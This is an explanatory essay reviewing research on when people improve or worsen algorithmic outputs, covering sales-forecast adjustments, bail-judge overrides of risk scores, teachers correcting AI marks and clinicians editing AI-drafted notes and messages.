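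In Blackjack, on moves where people made edits, they agreed with the model's original suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final suggestion 83.3% of the time. The researchers warn that higher agreement can reflect too much trust, since people with the better model agreed with it more but didn't play better. Some of the rise may instead come from players moving the sliders until the model suggested the move they already had in mind.

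Furby and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of related systems. In a 2024 study, people who could choose which part of an image a model should focus on labelled 72.7% of images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions. But in a 2023 study of a program that recommends documents, the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate after users edited the program's list of their interests. These users had an advantage over the dermatologists and card players because they were correcting statements about themselves.

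## Overriding forecasts and risk scores

Many companies use software to forecast how much of each product they will sell, and staff called demand planners often change the forecasts before the company orders stock. A planner might raise next week's sunscreen forecast from 100 bottles to 120 because a heatwave is coming. Judges, recruiters and social workers receive computed scores, but they usually accept or override a recommendation rather than change the score.

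Repair and damage rates don't fit forecasts well, because almost every forecast is slightly wrong before and after the planner changes it. Researchers instead ask whether the change brought the number closer to what the company sold.

### When planners change a sales forecast

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved the forecasts for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, particularly when they were large.

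A planner can be right that sales will rise and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the software forecasts 100 bottles and average sales in such a week would be 120. The forecast needs a change of b = 20. If the planner changes it by a, the average squared error changes by

a² − 2ab

The forecast improves only if this is negative, which requires a to have the same sign as b and be less than twice as large. Any new forecast between 100 and 140 therefore beats the original, but a planner who raises it to 150 ends up with a larger error than one who ignores the heatwave.

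Planners seem to have more trouble with the size of a change than with its direction. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examines more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at judging whether a forecast should go up or down and how far to lower it, but bad at judging how far to raise it.

Optimism is one likely reason. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that upward changes also went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, which they took as a sign of a general optimism bias. Some apparent optimism may instead be confusion about what the number is for. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, also by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes research in which forecasters overestimated sales because they did not distinguish a sales forecast from a demand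 plan. For example, a shop may sensibly stock 130 bottles to avoid running out, but that number would overestimate its likely sales.

Planners also react to noise. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger for an adjustment. If a product that averages 100 sales a week happens to sell 130 one week, a planner may raise the next forecast to 115. Nothing about the product has changed, so b is zero and the adjustment can only add error.

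The best reason to adjust a forecast is information that the software lacks, such as news that a large customer is leaving. But in the analysis of 147,000 forecasts, there was only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. They seemed to respond more to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales. Large downward changes may be an exception, because a planner probably needs a definite reason to cut a forecast in half but may raise one by a tenth just out of hope.

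Human judgment may help most where the software has little relevant data. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* compares salespeople with a model of their own pricing decisions. The model usually set more profitable prices, because it was consistent and could handle many cases, but the salespeople did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

### Two experiments on profit

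Two field experiments at car parts retailers tested whether merchants' changes raised profit, with opposite results. In the first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to remove from shops. Their overrides lowered profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

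This is consistent with the idea that people help most where data are scarce. A new part has a short sales history, and a merchant may know that the cars it fits are becoming popular. For a part that has sold for ten years, the tool has plenty of data and the merchant has less to add.

In the second experiment, merchants could change a forecast before an inventory algorithm used it to make the decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that this raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers, according to the study's web appendix.

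A larger share of new products can't easily explain the better result. Only 521 of the 17,476 products, or 3%, were in the growth stage. If the merchants had improved results only for those, and growth-stage products earned about as much as the others, profits on them would have had to rise by roughly 165% to produce the overall gain. The merchants must have either improved results for many established products too, or achieved very large gains on the few new ones without harming the rest.

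### Changing the input or the output

The two results suggest that it may be better to let people correct the information an algorithm uses than to let them overrule its decision. The two approaches can be equivalent in theory. Rekik (2017) shows mathematically that adjusting an order quantity amounts to updating the demand estimate and recalculating the order. But this holds only if the person adjusting the order makes the right calculation.

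Suppose a part earns $3 if it sells and loses $1 if it doesn't. Running out is then more costly than having one left over, so the shop should order more than it expects to sell. The standard rule is to choose the order so that

P(demand ≤ order) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is about 113.

A merchant then learns that a nearby garage is closing and expects average demand to fall to 80. If she changes the forecast, the algorithm cuts the order by 20, to 93. If she can only override the order, she may change it to 80, the number she expects to sell. Her information is equally good in both cases, but changing the order to 80 removes the 13 spare parts that the algorithm had added for a good reason, which lowers expected profit by about 3%.

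Editing an input can therefore combine the merchant's knowledge with the algorithm's strengths. But a merchant who raises a forecast out of optimism will make the algorithm order too much, and the earlier work on image classifiers showed that even a correct input can lead a model to a worse answer.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because neither randomly assigned some merchants to change inputs and others to override outputs. The tasks also differed, since the first experiment concerned removing products and the second also involved adding them to shops. The quality of the software and the merchants' incentives may have differed too. I think the input explanation is plausible, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because a difference of nearly 11 percentage points is much larger than the 3% in the example.

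Kesavan and colleagues measured both accuracy and profit, and found that more accurate forecasts need not mean higher profits. Accuracy alone wouldn't have shown which policy made more money. A merchant who improves the forecasts for ten expensive parts and slightly worsens those for a hundred cheap ones may lower average accuracy but still earn the company more. For the same reason, the finding that planners improve forecasts for just over half of products doesn't show whether their companies gain or lose.

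### Bail judges and an algorithm

Overrides are harder to evaluate when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A shop can usually see how much it sold, but if a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can know whether that person would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended jail when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

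A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends will usually prevent more misconduct, but this doesn't show that she is better at predicting who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

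effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge scores zero if they rank defendants in the same order as the algorithm, even if they are stricter or more lenient.

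The second rate in this formula includes people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 90% see misconduct in 14.2% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 14.0%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 13.8%, which estimates the average risk of the whole group, including those who were jailed.

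The researchers repeated this with different risk-score cut-offs to match each judge's release rate. The 13.8% in the example is their actual estimate for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing.

| Who goes free | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those the judges chose | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm recommended | Just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

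After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The table shows how the last result, which seems almost impossible, could arise. If judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and 15.9% of those released commit misconduct, there are 13.2 cases. Releasing all 100 would produce 14.7, so the 17 jailed defendants would add only 1.5 cases, a rate of about 9%. On these figures, the defendants judges jailed were less risky than those they released.

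The same calculation shows that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct *rate* but raise the number of offences and missed court dates from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the additional cases against the harm of jailing 17 people, most of whom would not have offended or missed court.

The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the one with the algorithm. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the 9% derived from it could plausibly be from close to zero to about 20%. The standard error is 14 points for the 69% and 6 points for the 90%.

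Both figures also depend heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A more cautious version of their method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumes the best or worst possible behavior from the remaining defendants. Under that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

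The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violence, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. This suggests that the results don't simply reflect judges having other aims, such as caring more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for fairness, since the judges who predicted misconduct better tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants of equal risk.

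### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in cases that looked similar on paper, so override rates would tell a court very little about which judges are best. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict who did better, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

Judges' skill persisted over time. After adjustment for noise, their estimated performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half. A court could in principle give more discretion to judges with a good record, but the estimates for individual judges are usually too imprecise. The court would need many cases per judge or a simpler way to measure skill.

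The better judges seem to differ from the worse ones in how they use information that the algorithm doesn't have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state.

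The worse judges also reacted more strongly to vivid events. After a released defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other defendants with low risk scores, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

These judges had little chance to gather their own information. They generally decided before the hearing, from the report that contained the algorithm's recommendation, and most hearings lasted under five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as signs of mental illness, but a judge who questioned defendants at length might learn more and override more accurately.

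Fear of blame may also influence overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in which judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, because a judge who releases someone against the software's advice has more to explain if that person commits a crime.

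### Hiring and child welfare

Overrides seem to do harm in hiring too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. If managers mostly overrode recommendations because they had good information about candidates, more overrides should have led to better hires. Some individual overrides could still have been right.

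Results were more encouraging at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the software should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

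This is better evidence of useful review than a high override rate, because it shows that people told correct scores from faulty ones. It doesn't show that they caught most of the faults. The benchmark was the score the software would have produced if it had worked properly, and that score can also be wrong about a family.

The screeners had listened to the caller and could look up records about the family, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty score. This gave them an advantage over the bail judges and over the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who often accepted wrong answers from a failing classifier. The score's errors also came from a malfunction, and a person who has read a family's file may find it easier to notice a score that makes no sense than to improve on one that is working as intended.

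Companies have a similar reason to keep people in charge of automated prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing algorithms listed at $23 million. They also mention thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at those prices would have corrected them. But someone who can catch such errors may still make ordinary prices worse by adjusting them.

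### Teachers correcting wrong marks

People don't always correct even obvious errors fully. In an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the student had answered either four of the five questions correctly and deserved 8, or only one and deserved 2. Each teacher had a list of which answers were right, so working out the fair mark took only simple arithmetic.

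The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be 3 points off.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "from a colleague" | Average gap, "from an AI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
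| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The AI label made no significant difference when marks were too lenient.

The label matters less than the error that remained in every group. Review reduced the average gap from 3 points to between 1.4 and 1.9, so roughly half of the error remained even though the teachers had the answers in front of them. The remaining gaps were larger for lenient marks, whatever the label. Some teachers may have noticed the error but thought that 2 out of 10 was too discouraging for a student who had got something right.

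Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decisions. I doubt this explanation. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both situations, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

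The experiment can't show whether teachers would change correct marks to wrong ones, because none of the suggestions was correct. It also can't show how much of the remaining gap the suggestion caused, because no group marked the work without one. For essays, the AI's error rate may be high enough that review would help even if teachers changed some correct marks to wrong ones. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports a 2026 test in which leading AI models agreed with the human degree classification only about half the time.

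### Letting people make small changes

If a company bans adjustments because they often make forecasts worse, people may refuse to use the forecasts at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether a little control would make people more willing to rely on an imperfect model.

In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and they earned more for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged if they chose it. Others could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and another group could change ten of the 20 by any amount.

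Two larger online experiments used the same task and a similar one, in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The table shows how many people chose the model.

| Changes allowed | Students, in the laboratory | States, online | Students, online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | – | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles or ranks each | – | 75% | 71% |
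| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | – | 68% |
| Any change to ten of the 20 | 73% | 77% | – |

People cared about being able to change the predictions, but cared little about how much they could change them. Those who could move each prediction by only 2 percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could move it by 10. On average, both groups changed the predictions by less than they were allowed to, by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

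Participants who could make small changes to the model's forecasts did better than those who couldn't make any, because more of them used the model. The experiments don't show that the changes themselves improved the predictions. Suppose people working alone are off by 25 percentiles on average and the model by 17.5. The average error is 22.6 if 32% of people use the model and 19.3 if 76% do. In the second group, changes by those who use the model could add more than 4 percentiles to its error before the group did as badly as the first.

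This benefit exists only if people can otherwise ignore the model. A company that automatically orders stock from its forecasts doesn't need to persuade anyone to use them, so better decisions have to justify letting staff adjust them. But staff who can't correct a system may still find ways to bypass it. In a fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and less likely to lose confidence in it after it made errors.

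Limiting the size of changes seems safer than limiting their number. In the airline task, people who could change ten predictions by any amount made larger changes than people with a limit of five ranks. They were no more accurate than people who couldn't change any predictions, even though far more of them chose the model. In the fourth experiment, small adjustments also led to better performance over time than unlimited ones.

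### Keeping only the useful part of an adjustment

A uniform limit on the size of adjustments would suit sales forecasts less well, because it would block the large downward ones that usually help. *Light-touch forecasting* proposes using the adjustments that planners tend to get right and reducing their involvement in the rest. This approach produced forecasts about as accurate as those from more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%. Planners could spend the time saved looking for information that the software lacks.

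Forecasting software could apply the same idea by letting planners choose the size of a decrease but not of an increase. Planners would indicate only that the forecast should go up, and the software would set the amount from past results. If sales had exceeded the original forecast by only 20 units on average when planners raised it by 50, the software would add 20.

Software can also correct adjustments after planners have made them. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing systematic bias from adjusted forecasts improved the forecasts' performance. The correction keeps the planner's information while removing some of the optimism. But planners who learn that the software shrinks their increases may start to exaggerate them, so a company would have to keep checking the correction against new sales.

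A limit on how much staff can adjust a model's output needs an exception for gross errors. If staff can change a price by at most 5%, they can't correct a textbook mistakenly priced at $23 million. The company could keep the limit for routine adjustments but let staff halt a decision that looks absurd and send it to a second person.

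## Revising drafts written by AI

A forecast is one number, but a draft contains many statements, and the person revising it can change any of them. Suppose an AI system listens to a clinic visit and drafts the doctor's note. The draft includes advice the doctor never gave, to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, and leaves out a CT scan that the doctor and patient discussed. The doctor has to notice both errors and describe the scan without getting its date or result wrong.

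When a clinician reviews an AI-drafted visit note that mentions aspirin, she only has to compare the mention with what she remembers. If the draft leaves out a scan, she has to go back over the visit and check that each part of it appears in the note to notice the omission. The sentence she adds about the scan is new text, and usually nobody reviews it after her.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

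*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review presents this figure alongside evidence on clinicians who edit and approve AI drafts, but in the original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), professional transcriptionists did most of the correcting.

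The study used 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own transcript, which they made by replaying the recording at different speeds. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

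| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software's transcript | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists lowered the number of significant errors by 427, or 91%. The physicians lowered it by another 20, about half of the remainder. These are net figures, so either group may also have added errors.

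The physicians had a harder task in one way, because the transcriptionists had already corrected the obvious errors. But some physicians seem to have barely read the notes. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these blanks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians also seem to have checked drugs more carefully than other details. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6 at this stage, while errors about physical examinations stayed at 15.

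A doctor who uses a newer AI tool often has no transcriptionist to review the draft first, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor predictor of what she will achieve alone. The drafts also differ, because speech-recognition software mostly mishears words, while a language model that summarizes a visit can also invent statements or leave out whole topics.

### Errors in AI-written visit notes

An *AI scribe* records a conversation between doctor and patient and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at an academic medical centre in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit.

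| Error in the draft | Drafts | Share of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant information missing | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Invented statement | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Real remark misattributed or wrongly included | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Possible bias against a group of patients | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that the physician rated 4 or 5. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had such an error. The true number may be higher, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. The pilot counted errors in drafts but not in finished notes, so it did not measure what share of the errors physicians fixed.

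The tool's vendor measured how much physicians edited 960 of the notes. They changed 9% of the words in the median note and nothing in 14.9% of notes. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A doctor who signs a draft unchanged may well have read it carefully, since physicians found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated. Physicians edited 85% of drafts, however. If the two samples were similar, at least 53% of all drafts had no noticeable fault but were edited anyway. Many of these edits may have made the notes clearer, but each could also have added an error.

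### How many faults doctors catch

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, studied a language model's drafts and the finished notes physicians made from them at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited the model's drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

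The researchers found one invented detail in the 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The 83% repair rate therefore rests on a single error. The physicians had also just written up the same patients themselves, which must have made the invented procedure easier to spot than it would be for a doctor who gets a draft at the end of a shift without having written one first.

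Doctors did much worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

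At least 65% of the doctors missed each error. Five of the 20 caught the diabetic emergency, and only one caught all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, so at least 20%, or four doctors, edited a faulty reply and still left the error in it. A clinic that treats any edit as proof of careful review would count these replies as checked.

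Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and repairing about 30% of faulty drafts would lower that share to roughly 16%. Review would then do more good than harm unless the doctors spoiled more than about 9% of the sound drafts. The reported figures cover only the four faulty drafts, so they don't show how many of the other 14 the doctors made worse.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The patients were fictitious, so doctors might read more carefully in practice. But they would also have full inboxes, and would probably see faulty drafts less often than one time in five.

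### Whether omissions are harder to find

O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. This is plausible, and an example from Zhou and colleagues illustrates it. A physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The shortened sentence reads normally, so only someone who remembered or replayed the original would know something was missing.

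Across all the dictated notes, the number of errors in which the software had dropped words fell from 2,829 to 133 after both rounds of review. About 4.7% of these errors remained, compared with 3.7% of all other errors. Dropped words were therefore slightly more likely to go uncorrected, but many were short, ordinary words that may not have been worth restoring.

Biro's simulation with faulty replies doesn't support the idea that human reviewers have particular trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI reviewers do, but that Biro's doctors caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. The simulation had only four planted errors, though, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. A misspelled drug name, for example, is easy to overlook for reasons unrelated to omission.

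Reviewers may find more omissions when a tool flags possible ones. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged 250 possible omissions flagged by a tool in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission. The physicians in the Californian pilot, who had no such list, reported omissions in only 18% of drafts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a hospital stay contains far more material than a clinic visit, but unaided readers probably miss many omissions.

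The two clinicians often disagreed about what counts as an omission. At least one of them called 141 of the flagged gaps meaningful, but both did so for only 71. For a second tool's list, the counts were 83 and 17. A repair rate for omissions therefore depends on whose list the researchers use. Two experts are more likely to agree that an invented splint is an error than that an omission is.

Reviewers seem to catch an omission much more easily when the text in front of them shows what is missing. In the drafted replies studied in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, clinicians tended to discard drafts that left part of the patient's question unanswered, and this fault was eight percentage points less common in the drafts they used. Failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care was slightly more common in those drafts. A clinician can find an unanswered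 question by rereading the patient's message, but she has to work out the need for urgent care herself. The difference for urgent care is only one or two messages, so the safest reading is that the clinicians' choice of drafts did not filter out this fault.

Omissions are also not always more harmful than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues report research in which AI-written notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. Reviewers judged 16.7% of the omissions and 44% of the inventions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Serious omissions and serious inventions therefore each had a rate of about 0.6%, although the first is a share of the transcript and the second a share of the note. A doctor who checks only for omissions would miss inventions that pose a similar risk.

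### How a draft anchors its editor

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. An anchored editor checks whether each sentence in the draft is acceptable, though she might have written something quite different from scratch. Unlike someone with automation bias, she may distrust the draft and still let it determine what she looks at.

The clearest example comes from *audio description*, the spoken narration that tells blind and low-vision people what a video shows. In *Making AI Drafts Count*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people who had never written audio description to describe five short videos. Each person described one video from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. A language model had produced half of these drafts from only an instruction to describe the scene. The rest came from a fuller system that used professional guidelines, the soundtrack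 and descriptions of earlier scenes. Editing took about 14 minutes per video with the fuller system's drafts and about 31 with the basic ones, compared with 38 minutes for writing from scratch.

Both drafts for a cooking video left out an instruction, shown prominently on the screen, to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 people who started from a blank page, 14 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the guided draft and one of the six who edited the basic draft. The instruction can't have been hard to see, since nearly everyone without a draft noticed it. The editors who missed it seem to have done so because they were working through a text that didn't mention it.

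Do and colleagues suggest that people with the basic draft were too busy with other corrections to notice the gap. That would explain why they did worse than people with the guided draft, who had much less to fix. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups are small and the researchers singled out this ingredient as an example. But the comparison with people who started from a blank page is valuable because it separates what people fail to notice in a video from what a draft leads them to overlook.

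A draft's wording can persist even when an editor improves the content. One participant noticed that a description of a scene from the film *Tangled* left out where Rapunzel was hiding, and added a sentence saying where. The new sentence called her "the woman", as the draft had.

The Seoul physicians also kept much of the draft's wording. Song and colleagues measured how much of each edited note's wording also appeared in the draft and in the same physician's handwritten note. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.83 with the draft and 0.69 with the handwritten note. One of the six physicians produced edited notes that were slightly closer to their own handwritten notes than to the drafts.

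This is weaker evidence of anchoring, because people start from a draft so they can keep its acceptable sentences. A score based on meaning was high for both comparisons (0.97 with the draft and 0.93 with the handwritten note), so the draft seems to have changed the physicians' wording more than what they reported.

A similar pattern appears in patient messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which primary care physicians with access to AI drafts sent significantly longer replies. Examples from the trial show physicians keeping the draft's pleasantries while rewriting its substance. A few extra polite phrases do little harm, but a patient may be worse off if the doctor corrects the facts in a reassuring draft and leaves its tone unchanged.

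Do and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, showing people the draft only after they have watched the video once. Similar designs, which make people judge before they see an AI's advice, have had mixed results. This one may work better for omissions, because a person who has already noted what matters has a list to check the draft against.

### What novices fixed, missed and added

The participants in the audio description study made many edits, but few of them corrected false statements. They deleted 664 passages from the basic drafts. Of those passages, 83% repeated information in a passage they kept, and only 19 were false, all from one video, an origami tutorial. They deleted 55 passages from the guided drafts, none of them false.

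The guided drafts contained false statements, but most editors left them in. In the origami video, the draft said to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. One of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft gave the wrong location for a circle drawn on a diagram of a neuron. Two of 15 editors changed that description, one by removing the word "center" and the other by specifying the centre of the neuron's yellow body.

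People restored a missing ingredient to the guided draft more often (five of eight) than they corrected a wrong angle (one of 13), although omissions are supposed to be harder to find. The ingredient appeared on the screen in words, but to check the angle, people had to watch the paper closely and estimate how far it had turned. How easily a person can check a detail may matter more than whether it is missing or wrong.

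One editor in the study also replaced a good detail with a bad one. The guided draft for the cooking video described fritters with chili sauce, and the participant changed the sauce to ketchup. The video shows only a red sauce. The AI system had taken "chili sauce" from the video's YouTube description, which the editing screen did not display. The participant probably thought "ketchup" was at least as accurate, and had no way to check. Kudryavtsev and colleagues' speech-correction model made similar mistakes when it worked without the recording.

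The editing software also added errors. An audio description can either play during a gap in the dialogue or pause the video while it plays. Whenever someone changed a description's text, the software set it to pause the video, and the person had to switch it back. In 13 cases, people left the pause even though their new text would have fit in the gap. Nobody chose these pauses, and someone who checked only the text wouldn't find them.

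Other additions are harder to classify. One participant wrote that Rapunzel was afraid a sleeping man "may wake up at any moment". Under traditional guidelines, describers should report what they see and leave interpretation to the audience, so the sentence is an error. More recent research suggests that interpretation may help blind and low-vision audiences in some contexts. Any count of added errors would depend on which standard the graders followed.

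Do and colleagues didn't evaluate the finished descriptions, so these cases show how editing can add faults but not how often it does. The participants were also novices, although volunteers like them write many of the audio descriptions for online videos.

### Changing what was already right

Studies that grade edited translations have come closer to measuring how often editing adds errors. Minder and colleagues compared two groups of editors. The subject experts introduced an error into 25% of the correct passages they changed, and the translators and linguists introduced one into 35% of theirs.

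Editing passages that were already correct therefore carried a considerable risk of adding errors and, by the graders' standard, removed none. About a third of the experts' edits and a quarter of the translators' changed such passages. Editors often don't know which passages are correct, so they can't limit themselves to necessary changes. But they could leave a sentence alone when their only reason for changing it is that they would have phrased it differently.

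The risk is probably lower in visit notes, since doctors know what happened in their own consultations. Researchers could check this by examining the drafts that the Californian physicians edited without having found a fault.

A poor draft can also create extra work. Do and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that translators who anchor on a flawed machine translation may spend more effort than if they had translated from scratch. A few participants in Do and colleagues' own study said much the same about the basic drafts.

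The discharge notes from Seoul tentatively suggest that editing can lower quality. Three emergency physicians who hadn't written any of the notes rated them all from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

| | Written by hand | AI draft | Draft after editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
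| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

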